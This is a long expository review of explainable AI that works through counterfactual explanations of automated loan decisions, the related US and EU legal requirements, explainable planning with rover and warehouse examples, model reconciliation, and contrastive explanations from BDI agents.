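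The question about changing a factor is more useful when information has both proper and improper uses. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of race in college admissions, which American colleges could lawfully consider within limits at the time. Knowing that a college considered an applicant's race would not do much to show whether it used race properly, but knowing that she would have been admitted if she were of another race might.

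Comparing two cases tests consistency. A bank may treat income as decisive, but if it relied heavily on income in one application and hardly at all in a similar one, people could not predict or trust its decisions.

Answering "at least one" question is a weak requirement, because a lender could give Ana a list of factors without telling her what would have changed the result, or the reverse. If the questions have different answers, a lender that can choose which one to answer also has some choice over which factors to mention.

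### Local explanation and counterfactual faithfulness

Doshi-Velez and colleagues rely on two technical ideas to show that engineers can answer the questions. The first is local explanation. They expect engineers to find the main factors in a decision by systematically varying the inputs and seeing which changes affect the outcome most. These factors can differ from person to person, so a poor payment history may explain one loan refusal and a low income another. They think this should work because engineers already train models so that tiny changes in the input do not cause large and chaotic changes in the output. Adversarial attacks on image classifiers show that this training does not always succeed.

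The second idea is *counterfactual faithfulness*, which means that an explanation should correctly predict what happens when the inputs change. If a lender tells a man that his income determined his refusal, and his income then rises, he can reasonably expect to get the loan. The prediction only has to hold for related cases. An explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient should still hold for a slightly less frail patient of the same age, but it need not hold for a young cancer patient.

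To make this testable, they separate the AI system from the explanation system. The AI system takes an input x and gives an output f(x). The explanation system supplies a rule eₓ that a person can understand and that also gives an output for any input. Let N(x) be the set of inputs that differ from x by at most a small change. The explanation is faithful if

> eₓ(x′) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x)

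An engineer can test this by running both systems on the original case and on slightly altered versions of it. The method resembles LIME, which also fits a simple rule around one case, but here the rule must match every nearby output rather than approximate it.

The test is also stricter than checking that two systems agree about real people. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, and a second model imitates it fairly well by using race. If an engineer changes a defendant's race but keeps his age and record the same, the second model's prediction can change while the first model's does not. The test therefore shows that the second model is a false explanation of the first, as long as the engineer varies race.

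Because agreement can be counted, a regulator could require faithful explanations for a certain proportion of decisions, or only in certain contexts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues like this flexibility because it would let a system use more complicated logic in the few cases that need it. But the people in those cases may be those with unusual circumstances, who probably have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

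### Explaining a process without examining it

Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that both ideas can work without any knowledge of how the system reached its decision. To check whether race played an improper role in a loan decision, an investigator can change only the applicant's race and run the system again. If the outcome changes, race played a role, and the law requires no further information, so the lender can keep its code secret. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues also defined an explanation as a description of the process, and it is odd to say that someone can describe a process without knowing how it went.

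The two claims are easier to reconcile if "process" means how the factors affected the outcome. When a loan officer explains a refusal, we want to know which facts about the applicant she considered and what difference they made. We don't expect her to describe the signals in her brain. Doshi-Velez and colleagues make this comparison themselves. An investigator can learn a lot about how the factors affected the outcome by varying the inputs.

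This reading still leaves out some legally important facts. Suppose the lender's managers chose the $40,000 threshold because they knew it would exclude most people from one ethnic group. Their system would make exactly the same decisions as that of a lender that chose $40,000 to limit defaults, so nobody could tell the two lenders apart by varying the inputs. Plaintiffs in most discrimination cases need evidence of intention, and for that a court would need the managers' emails or testimony.

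Even when nobody cares about intentions, a rule that passes the test may describe a different process from the one the system followed, which is Sheh and Monteath's worry about post hoc rationalisations. This smaller problem matters less as N(x) gets larger, because fewer rules will agree with the system on every case.

### Ana's answers

Ana has an income of $30,000, one overdue payment and $10,000 in savings. She can ask the lender the three questions in several ways.

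| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What were the main factors? | Savings, if we change one factor at a time; all three, if we also change factors together |
| Would an income of $40,000 have changed the decision? | No |
| Would having no arrears have changed it? | No |
| Would savings of $50,000 have changed it? | Yes |
| Why did Ben get a loan when Ana did not? | He has a higher income and no arrears |
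| Why did Carla get a loan when Ana did not? | She has more in savings |
| Why did Ben and Carla get the same decision? | Ben qualified through his income and payment record, and Carla through her savings |

All these answers are true, but someone who hears only some of them could be misled. Ana might ask about her income and then her arrears, be truthfully told no both times, and conclude that neither matters, but they are the only two factors that explain why Ben got a loan and she did not. Removing one cause leaves the other in place, as with the two arsonists in the dry forest.

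The second question makes this mistake more likely because it refers to changing "a certain factor". The lender could avoid the problem by also saying what would happen if Ana changed two factors together. Three factors give only three pairs, but 30 give 435 and 300 give 44,850, so someone would have to decide which pairs are worth mentioning.

The answer to the third question depends on what counts as similar. Ana and Ben have the same savings, while Ana and Carla have the same income and payment record. Either pair could count as "similar-looking", and the two comparisons point to different factors, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't say how to choose between them.

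### Is "refused for low savings" faithful?

Suppose the lender tells Ana that it refused her for low savings. To test this explanation, we first have to turn it into a rule that gives an output for every applicant. The obvious rule is

> Refuse if savings are below $50,000; otherwise approve.

The simple rule agrees with the lender's real rule in seven of the eight combinations of high or low savings, high or low income, and arrears or none. The real rule accepts people like Ben, who have low savings, high income and no arrears, but the simple rule refuses them. Whether the explanation is faithful therefore depends on whether Ben is close enough to Ana to be in N(x).

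| Changes that count as small | What the test finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving any one factor across its threshold | Both rules approve Ana if her savings change, and refuse her otherwise | faithful |
| Moving any two factors across their thresholds | The rules disagree if her income and arrears both change | unfaithful |
| Up to $5,000 in income and in savings, and clearing the arrears | Both rules refuse her in every case | faithful |
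| Up to $10,000 in income and in savings, and clearing the arrears | The rules disagree if her income reaches $40,000 and her arrears are gone | unfaithful |

The result for changes of up to $5,000 is the most worrying. The explanation passes because no change that small would get Ana a loan, and a test that includes no approved case can't show which factors led to the refusal. A rule that refused every applicant would also pass, as would an explanation based on an irrelevant factor, provided that factor stayed the same throughout the test.

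The sentence can also be turned into a weaker rule, that Ana would get the loan if her savings reached $50,000 and nothing else changed. This rule is true, and it is probably what most people would expect if told that savings determined the decision. But it doesn't cover what happens if her income and arrears change, so it can't explain the difference between her and Ben.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that counterfactual faithfulness lets people answer both the question about changing a factor and the question about comparing cases. Changing one factor at a time is enough to show that a change in savings would have reversed Ana's decision, but comparing Ana with Ben requires at least two changes at once, and so a larger neighbourhood. A regulator who adopted this test would therefore have to specify which changes count as small, possibly separately for each question.

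### Missing terms and proxies

Ana's three factors already have names, but many systems take in thousands of pixel values or medical codes, which an explanation has to translate into terms such as "hypertension" or "street sign". Engineers generally do this by training the system on many examples that people have labelled with the right term. Doshi-Velez and colleagues see few difficulties if a law states in advance which terms an explanation may have to use.

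The difficulty is greater in lawsuits, where the relevant terms often become clear only after the decision. A doctor can answer a new question about an old diagnosis, but a computer system can't relate its decisions to patients' ages if nobody recorded the ages. Courts have some experience with missing evidence and can assume the worst about a party that should have had the information, or hold it liable for poor record-keeping. The parties can also agree on a substitute term, or engineers may be able to train the system to recognise a new one. All of this is easier if the company has stored the data from each decision so that someone can run it again.

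Changing a factor is also harder for some inputs than for others. The lender can type in a different income. To find out whether a security system treats women differently, an engineer would need pictures of two faces that differ only in gender, and it is not clear that two such faces exist.

A machine learning model can use a trait it was never given, because it can often infer a person's age, gender or social class from her shopping. This makes it unsafe to assume, as people often do, that a decision-maker who doesn't know someone's race can't have used it. If the lender's system used shopping records but had no input for age, there would be no "age" to change, so the second question would have no direct answer even though the lender could still be treating older applicants worse.

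Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that companies must collect sensitive information to check that their systems do not use it improperly. They want regulation to prevent companies from using this information for anything else. Otherwise, a company could show that its software ignores race while a manager looks up each applicant's race before making the final decision.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't think explanation is always the right tool. Statistics can show that a lender approves more men than women with the same finances, but not what happened in a particular case. A mathematical proof can be better than statistics or an explanation, as with encryption, but only when people can specify exactly what the system should do. They doubt that anyone needs an explanation of why a toaster stopped toasting, and requiring explanations from every system would be expensive, especially for small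 companies, and might push engineers towards worse systems that are easier to explain.

### Objections from Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan

Barocas and colleagues criticise the kind of explanation that would answer the first two questions in the 2017 paper, though they do not discuss the paper itself. They examine counterfactual explanations and the "principal reasons" that lenders give under American credit law. Both mention only a few factors, and both seem easy to automate. Barocas and colleagues argue that the usefulness of these explanations depends on four assumptions that are often false.

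The first is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. A lender might add an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to five times her years in her current job, and approve scores of at least 60. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 55, so the lender tells her that she needs $5,000 more income. If she takes a new job that pays $48,000, her years in the job drop to zero and her score falls to 48. If she instead stays another six months and gets a $2,500 raise, she scores 42.5 + 17.5 = 60 and gets the loan with only half the increase in income that the lender advised.

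Another assumption is that training data can show which changes are equivalent. Based on the spread of incomes and job lengths, $5,000 of income might equal a year in a job in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant, which also differs from person to person. Which factors an explanation should mention also depends on its purpose. An applicant who wants a loan needs to know what she can easily change. If she suspects discrimination, she needs to know about the factors she can't change, because a lender that mentions only the easiest change could hide that her race counted heavily against her.

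People also have goals besides getting a loan, and lenders know little about those goals. Advice to stay in a job is bad for an applicant who needs the health insurance another job offers. And if the lender doesn't mention that length of employment matters, an applicant may change jobs for unrelated reasons and spoil her next application.

Last, people tend to assume that the model is stable, that its output always moves in one direction as a factor rises, and that it only gives a yes or no. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so advice can go out of date while someone is following it. Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed that lenders should have to honour a counterfactual like a promise. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target would be worse off. And a borrower who would accept only a low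 interest rate learns little from hearing how to qualify for a high one.

Most of these objections concern explanations used as advice, so they are less damaging to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who mainly want to find out whether a past decision used its factors properly. Ana's savings could have determined the refusal even if she can't realistically save another $40,000. But the 2017 paper also mentions improving future decisions as a reason to give explanations, and its example of the man whose income rises assumes that he can change his income without changing anything else.

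Barocas and colleagues also object to both uses because whoever chooses which factors to mention has power over the person who hears the explanation. A lender that sells savings accounts could truthfully tell Ana that saving $40,000 would be enough, without mentioning that a $10,000 raise and clearing one overdue payment would also be enough. To choose advice that suits her, a lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, and collecting this information would invade her privacy.

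Ana could choose for herself if the lender gave her several explanations or let her try out changes on a website. The credit company Credit Karma has such a simulator. But the more changes people can try, the more easily they can reconstruct the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty for lenders to act in the applicant's interests, as a lawyer must for a client, and want research on what people do after receiving an explanation.

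### What the law requires

Under American credit law, a lender that refuses an applicant has to send a notice with specific reasons, in practice no more than four. An official sample form includes "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". As Barocas and colleagues explain, the lender has to give its actual reasons and can't leave out a principal one, but it does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender therefore has to answer the question about main factors, but not the other two.

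The law does not define a principal reason. An official interpretation suggests two methods for lenders that score applicants. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the other compares them with the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender awards points for each of Ana's factors and requires a total of 60:

| | Income | Payment record | Savings | Total |
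|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 20 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 15 | 30 | 70 |

Ana falls furthest short on her payment record when compared with people who only just passed, and on savings when compared with all applicants, by 20 points in each case. The lender could lawfully use either method, so the choice of reference case affects her legal notice just as it affected her Shapley values.

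The EU's GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found she was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

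The judgment's reference to a procedure resembles the 2017 paper's definition of explanation as a description of a process. But the Court added that it could be enough to tell the woman how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which matches the paper's question about changing a factor. The case law therefore has the same tension between describing a process and predicting outputs. If Ana's lender explained its decision by describing the effect of different data, it would still have to decide whether to mention changes to two factors at once.

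Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when a decision significantly affects someone who thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when a loan officer relies on a score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. "Main elements" seems closest to the question about main factors, but no Court of Justice ruling has yet settled how much detail the article requires.

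Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, so the postponement may not cover it.

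None of these laws expressly requires a lender to compare Ana with another applicant. One practical reason is that the lender can't tell her why Ben got a loan without revealing something about his income and payment record. The Court dealt with a related conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

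## Fox and colleagues: six questions about a plan

Ana's lender made a single decision, but a planner chooses a sequence of actions and may include an action only because a later one depends on it. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that explanation methods designed for single decisions miss these dependencies. A feature attribution may show which features of the situation led a system to pick an action, but not how that action helps the system reach its long-term objective.

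A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a collection of facts, such as "Rover1 is at waypoint 3". Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. For example, Rover1 can drive from waypoint 3 to waypoint 0 only if it is at waypoint 3 and there is a usable route. After the drive, it is at waypoint 0 and no longer at waypoint 3. Many sequences of actions usually reach the goal, so the problem also includes a *plan metric*, such as total duration or cost, for comparing them.

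In *Explainable Planning*, a workshop paper posted online in September 2017, Fox, Long and Magazzeni ask what it would take to explain the choices of a planner, rather than those of a learned model. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had recently started a programme on explainable AI that was mainly about machine learning. Fox and colleagues thought planning had an advantage because people write a planner's model in terms of objects and actions they already understand. By convention, the model also describes only what each action does, not when to use it, so a user can follow the model without knowing how the planner searches.

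### What the asker wants to know

Fox and colleagues treat a request for explanation as an attempt to get knowledge that the asker lacks and believes the system has. A true answer can therefore fail because the asker already knew it. Their example is "Because it got me closer to the goal." Halpern and Pearl's definition also excludes such answers.

The same view counts against explaining a plan by describing the algorithm's steps. Many planners choose actions with a heuristic, which estimates the remaining distance to the goal by solving an easier version of the problem. A planner could display that one action had a heuristic value of 7 and another had 9. But most users don't know what these numbers measure, and those who do still wouldn't know what was wrong with the second action. Fox and colleagues conclude that putting the algorithm's steps into ordinary language is generally not what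 people need.

This depends on who is asking. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, distinguish between end users, people who write the model, and people who design the algorithm. An algorithm designer trying to find out why a search took so long may want the narration that Fox and colleagues reject.

### The six questions

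The 2017 paper lists six questions that an explainable planner should be able to answer.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The later action that this one makes possible, or an answer to the next question |
| Why didn't you do something else? | A plan that uses the alternative and is no better |
| Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | A comparison by the metric the asker has in mind |
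| Why can't you do that? | An unmet precondition, or a reason why the goal would be out of reach |
| Why do I need to replan now? | The fact that the plan relied on and that has turned out false |
| Why do I not need to replan now? | Why a surprising event does no harm, or why it was no surprise |

The answer to "Why did you do that?" is sometimes simple but hard to see. In one electricity network, a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, because by evening demand would have been too high for the network to change its configuration. An operator might well miss a connection between actions hours apart. In a short plan she can see such connections herself, so Fox and colleagues think she probably means "why did you do that, when I would have done this?" Her question then contrasts two actions, as in van Fraassen's theory.

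To answer it, the planner has to find out what would have happened otherwise. Fox and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. Follow the original plan up to the point where the asker would have acted differently.
2. Insert the asker's action.
3. Plan again from the state that results.
4. Compare the new plan with the original.

The trouble is that the planner may simply undo the inserted action. If the asker would have sent a rover to waypoint 1, the new plan may send it there, bring it straight back and continue as before. This plan is bound to look worse than the original, but it doesn't test whether going to waypoint 1 could have been useful. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding the planner from returning to the state where the asker intervened. The planner can still rejoin the original plan a few steps later, in which case they would show the asker the cost of each branch:

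> C_A = c(A) + c(α₁) + … + c(αₖ)
>
> C_B = c(B) + c(β₁) + … + c(βₖ)

Here A is the planner's action, B is the asker's, and the α's and β's are the actions that follow A and B respectively. Fox and colleagues also want to let the asker insert further actions, because her first action may make sense only as part of a longer plan.

Comparing the quality of two plans assumes that the asker and the planner use the same metric. Many planners can minimise duration, but few can minimise anything else in complex problems, so an asker who cares about money may have a cheaper plan in mind. Fox and colleagues would use VAL, a program that checks plans, to score both plans by her metric. They also accept the answer that the planner used a different metric, provided its plan scores better on that metric. This answer explains the disagreement, though the asker may reasonably reply that the planner should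 have minimised cost.

"Why can't you do that?" is easy to answer when a precondition fails, and VAL already reports such failures. The question is much harder to answer when the action is possible but the goal cannot be achieved. Model checking can sometimes prove this by showing that the goal is false in every state the system can reach. Fox and colleagues admit that turning an exhaustive search into a short argument is extremely challenging, and that a proof that no plan exists does not explain why none exists.

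The last two questions arise because a plan has to be carried out after it is made. In an underwater inspection, monitoring software kept a list of the facts the plan relied on. At time 215, the vehicle detected that no usable route connected waypoints 32 and 36. The plan scheduled travel between them at time 401, so the software could identify the false assumption and the action that was no longer possible about 186 time units in advance.

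The software could not answer the sixth question so easily. If a current slows the vehicle, an observer may expect the plan to fail even though the schedule has enough slack to absorb the delay. Or the plan may be on track, and the observer may have expected something else. For delays, Fox and colleagues point to research on flexible schedules, but they give no worked example.

### Why did Rover0 take the rock sample?

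The paper's main example comes from a planning competition. Two rovers have to collect rock data at waypoint 0, collect soil data at waypoint 2, photograph an object, and transmit all three results to a lander. A planner called POPF produces a plan that lasts 53.003 time units. With times rounded, it looks roughly like this:

| Time | Rover0 | Rover1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | drives to waypoint 0 | drives to waypoint 0 |
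| 5–18 | samples the rock and drives back to waypoint 1 | calibrates its camera, takes the photograph and sets off |
| 18–28 | transmits the rock data | drives to waypoint 2 and begins sampling the soil |
| 28–53 | does nothing | finishes sampling and transmits the photograph and soil data |

Suppose a user asks why Rover0 took the rock sample. The simplest answer is that Rover0 needed the sample to transmit the rock data later. This is true, but the user can see it for herself because the plan has only 12 actions.

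A better interpretation is "Why didn't Rover1 take the sample?", since Rover1 is the only alternative. Fox and colleagues answer this by removing Rover0's sampling action from the problem and planning again from the start, instead of using the insertion procedure. The new plan takes 63.006 units, and Rover1 does everything. The answer is therefore that not using Rover0 for the sample leads to a worse plan.

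The two schedules show that the extra 10 units are spent transmitting the rock data. Rover0 did this while Rover1 was on its way to the soil, but in the new plan Rover1 does it at the end. The answer is still not very satisfactory, because it doesn't explain why Rover0 is now idle. If Rover1 takes over the rock, one would expect Rover0 to take over something else.

The user asks why Rover1 does everything. Fox and colleagues require the plan to contain at least one action by Rover0. The planner sends Rover0 to waypoint 0, where it does nothing, and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. The new plan meets the requirement without making use of Rover0, much like a plan that undoes an inserted action.

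The second and third plans are equally good by the metric used here, duration, since both take 63.006 units. Fox and colleagues nevertheless call the third plan even worse than the second because it contains an extra action. If we counted actions instead, the second plan, with 11, would be better than the original, with 12, and the planner's earlier answer would be wrong. Their third question should reveal this confusion over the metric.

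They next require Rover0 to perform an action that achieves one of the goals, and the planner can't find a plan in which Rover0 does this without sampling the rock. This answer is closer to what the user wants, but it only reports a failed search. POPF might have missed a plan, and the user still doesn't know what prevents Rover0 from helping.

The real reason, found in the problem specification, is that sampling the rock is the only useful task Rover0 can do. Rover0 can't reach waypoint 2 to collect the soil data, and the only camera that can be calibrated for the photograph is on Rover1.

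None of the new plans contains this reason. Fox and colleagues had to look it up in the model, although the failed search gave them a rough idea of where to look. This supports their claim that someone asking a question wants knowledge the system already has, but it also shows that replanning may not be enough to extract that knowledge.

### Turning questions into planning problems

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, including Long and Magazzeni, developed the replanning approach into a general method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). They first studied which questions people ask about plans. Fifteen people with no background in planning watched videos of three plans: a family crossing a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. They wrote down 168 questions, an average of 11 each.

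| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than not? | 75 |
| Why A in this state, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan, rather than in it? | 17 |
| Why is A before (or after) B, rather than the other way round? | 10 |
| Why is A outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why is A at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why is A not in a certain period, rather than in it? | 2 |
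| Anything else | 17 |

The first seven types cover about 90% of the questions, and Krarup and colleagues conclude that people mostly ask contrastive questions. This reading is generous, because about half of the questions in these types ask why an action is in the plan, and they count as contrastive because the researchers could add "rather than not". Only the 35 questions of the second type name another action as the alternative.

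The result may also depend on how well people know the system. The participants had received detailed descriptions, and for two of the videos the researchers told them to ask only about decisions in the plan. Krarup and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Penney and colleagues in which people assessed a program that played the video game *StarCraft*. Over 70% of the questions in that study were "what" questions, often about information people could not see.

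Krarup and colleagues turn each of the seven types of question into a restriction on the original problem. Given a problem Π and the asker's condition φ, they construct a new problem Π × φ, whose solutions are plans for Π that also satisfy φ. To force an action into the plan, they invent a fact that only this action makes true and add it to the goal. To keep an action out, they invent a fact that starts out true and that the action makes false, then require it to be true at the end. An ordinary planner can solve the new problem. The user then compares the new plan with the original and can ask another question.

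In their example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets around a warehouse. The original plan takes 20.003 time units. Tom prepares shelves 6 and 1 and then drives to shelf 2, apparently for no reason. If a user asks why, the program forbids the trip and makes a new plan, which takes 23.502 units. Tom makes the trip because two robots can't occupy the same place, and he would otherwise be in the way when Jerry arrives at shelf 1 with a pallet. In the new plan, Tom goes back and fetches this pallet himself. A user who compares the two plans can probably work out the reason for the trip, which nobody could do in the rover example.

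The method works less well when the asker wants to add an action. If she asks why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the planner has Tom prepare it and then continue as before. The new plan takes 23.004 units, but it doesn't show whether shelf 4 could have been useful. Krarup and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version that requires a chain of effects from the new action to a goal. Tom now puts a pallet down on shelf 4, picks it up again and carries on, for a total of 29.003 units. This meets the requirement, but the plan would still work without the detour. Ruling out all such detours would probably need a much longer search.

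With an optimal planner, the asker's restriction can never produce a plan better than the original, because every plan for Π × φ is also a plan for Π. Real planners often stop before they find the best plan, so the restriction may lead to a better one. Krarup and colleagues tested 840 automatically generated restrictions on standard problems, and one restriction improved the metric of a warehouse plan from about 256 to 171. They say that in such cases the system should report that the new plan appears to be better. For 86 of the restricted problems, the planner found no plan in the time allowed. Krarup and colleagues leave the user to interpret such failures, so the fourth of Fox and colleagues' questions remains mostly unanswered.

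Krarup and colleagues also tested the system on 20 volunteers in two groups of ten. Both groups saw the new plan beside the original, but only one group saw the differences marked in colour and the costs highlighted. When asked whether the explanations were satisfying, that group's median answer was "somewhat agree", and the other group's was "neutral". The study therefore tests the highlighting more than the replanning, and it measures satisfaction rather than understanding. Some of the people who saw the highlighting still wanted the logic behind an action or an argument for it, which is roughly what the answers about Rover0 lacked.

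### Model reconciliation

In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed a rival account, *model reconciliation*, in which people need explanations because they have the wrong model of the problem. Suppose a user wrongly believes that Rover0 can reach waypoint 2. She will expect it to collect the soil, so the planner's plan will look wasteful. Telling her that Rover0 can't get there would correct the mistake faster than showing her a succession of worse plans.

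The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues states the idea formally. Let Π be the planner's model, Π_H the user's, and π a plan that is optimal in Π but not in Π_H. An explanation E is a set of changes to the user's model such that

> Π_H + E = Π′_H, and π is optimal in Π′_H.

The planner searches for the smallest such set. If the user is wrong about something that doesn't affect the best plan, the explanation leaves it out. There may be several smallest sets, and the survey cites evidence that users don't find them equally valuable.

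Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish this from *inference reconciliation*, which is for users who have the right model but can't search it as well as the planner can. They place replanning in response to users' questions in the second category. However, the question alone doesn't show which kind of help the user needs. Someone who asks "Why did Rover0 take the rock sample?" might be wrong about the routes, or might know every route but not have worked out the consequences.

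Krarup and colleagues object mainly to the assumptions of model reconciliation. The original version requires the planner to know the user's model, although later versions allow for a set of possible models. It also requires optimal plans, which no algorithm can always find for problems with time and numbers. Their method needs only a shared vocabulary. It also lets the user conclude that the planner is wrong, whereas model reconciliation, at least in its basic form, changes only the user's model. If the route to waypoint 2 is passable but the planner's map is out of date, basic model reconciliation will change the user's model to match the outdated map.

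The two approaches can work together. Replanning can show that Rover0 has nothing else to do, and correcting the user's model can show why. Krarup and colleagues call model reconciliation complementary to their method.

### How people explain the difference between two plans

Another way to find the reason is to remove parts of the problem until the difference between the plans disappears. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) call this *abstraction*. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, they investigate whether people's own explanations have the same form.

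One of their tasks is to deliver meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. Driving takes 10 minutes from the depot to the grocer, 15 from the grocer to the butcher and 20 from the depot to the butcher. Meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. A refrigerated truck can visit the grocer first and drive for 25 minutes in total, but an unrefrigerated one has to visit the butcher first and drive for 35. Without the rule about spoiling, both trucks could take the shorter route, so the rule explains the difference.

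They measure how well an abstraction α explains a difference with two numbers. Let M be the metric, π the original plan, π′ the plan under the asker's restriction, and π_α and π′_α the corresponding plans after the abstraction. Then

> convergence = 1 − |M(π_α) − M(π′_α)| / |M(π) − M(π′)|
>
> perturbation = |M(π) − M(π_α)| / M(π)

Convergence is 1 if the difference disappears completely, and perturbation is 0 if the abstraction leaves the quality of the original plan unchanged. Removing the spoiling rule gives a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0, which is ideal. In another task, the user asks why it takes longer to build two houses with a train than with a cart. Part of the reason is that a train needs a rail. Removing this requirement also makes the difference disappear, but it allows a faster plan than the original cart plan, so the perturbation is above 0.

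Twenty participants each explained eight differences, which gave 160 explanations. In three of the eight cases, the restriction made the problem unsolvable.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Explanations that matched at least one abstraction | 151 of 160 |
| Explanations that gave a cause, not just a description | 123 of 160 |
| Matching explanations that used only one abstraction | 71 of 151 |
| Abstractions that removed the whole difference | 159 of 265 |
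| Of those, abstractions that left the original plan's quality unchanged | 127 of 159 |
| Abstractions that made no difference | 48 of 265 |

The 94% in the first result does not show that people think by simplifying the problem, because a researcher can usually remove any feature that someone mentions and call the result an abstraction. Even "longer travel time" counted. The figure does suggest that people's reasons are in a form that a computer could search for.

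The researchers estimate that about 81% of the content of the explanations came from outside the two plans, such as from the problem description or the participants' own reasoning. A display that only highlights the differences between two plans therefore leaves out most of what people say when they explain those differences.

People often gave more than one reason, although the researchers had expected that a single abstraction would usually be enough. Some of these reasons were wrong. In a task about a satellite, several participants blamed a delay on the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing other things. A program that imitates human explanations should presumably copy their form but not mistakes like this.

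### Contrastive answers from agents

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies systems that can answer a contrastive question without replanning. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program whose designers specify its goals, the ways to achieve each goal, and the conditions under which each way is available. These form a tree that already contains the agent's reasons for an action.

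Suppose an agent wants coffee and fetches its own staff card to use the kitchen. Asked why, it gives six reasons: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office, it preferred its own card to a borrowed one, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop. If someone asks why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the only relevant reasons are that it had its own card and preferred to use it. The other four would apply equally to fetching a colleague's card.

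Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to see how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant.

He then ran an experiment with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three scenarios. Participants received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. He analysed 104 of 161 responses, excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both systems, with medians of 3.5 and 3.67 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 to 3.2. But participants did not rate the contrastive explanations higher in quality. When everyone saw both versions, they preferred the contrastive one in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two, and had no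 clear preference in the other two.

More surprisingly, trust did not differ significantly between people who received no explanation and those who received either kind of explanation. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. The systems in the study had behaved correctly, so this lower confidence was misplaced. Winikoff suspects that a long or complicated explanation can reduce confidence.

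In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive answer explained why it had not tossed the pancake instead. That answer left out that the pancake was ready to flip, so someone who had wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment would have learned nothing useful. Winikoff therefore recommends letting the asker state the contrast.

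## Where the two lists of questions disagree

Fox and colleagues posted their six questions about plans in September 2017, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues posted three questions about decisions that November. Neither paper cites the other, so readers have to infer the disagreements from what each group wrote about its own problem.

Both groups deny that a record of the computation is an explanation. Early expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, offered such a record by listing the rules that had led to a conclusion, but critics complained that the list left out the system's goals and strategy (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020, *Machine Reasoning Explainability*). Fox and colleagues reject the record because most users wouldn't learn what they wanted to know from it, while Doshi-Velez and colleagues reject it because the law doesn't need it. So an engineer who can read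 a planner's search log might have a use for it, but even a readable log would contain more than a court needs to find out whether race affected a loan decision.

Both groups also depend on being able to rerun a system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues count this as an advantage of computers over people, who often misreport their own reasons. Fox and colleagues point out that most planners' choices are deterministic and repeatable.

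### Changing the inputs or changing the action

Doshi-Velez and colleagues change the facts of a case to see whether the decision changes, while Fox and colleagues keep the facts fixed and change an action in the plan to see what happens to the rest of it.

The second method suits plans better than single decisions. If an engineer forces the output of Ana's lender's system to "approve", the system has nothing left to compute, whereas raising her savings to $50,000 makes it produce a new decision. When Fox and colleagues take the rock sample away from Rover0, the planner still has to work out which rover will collect it, which will transmit the data, and when.

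In formal terms the methods are closer than they look. Čyras and colleagues describe any system as yielding an outcome o from information i, and they put two questions in the same notation:

> Why o rather than o′, given i?
>
> If the information had been i′, would the outcome have been o′?

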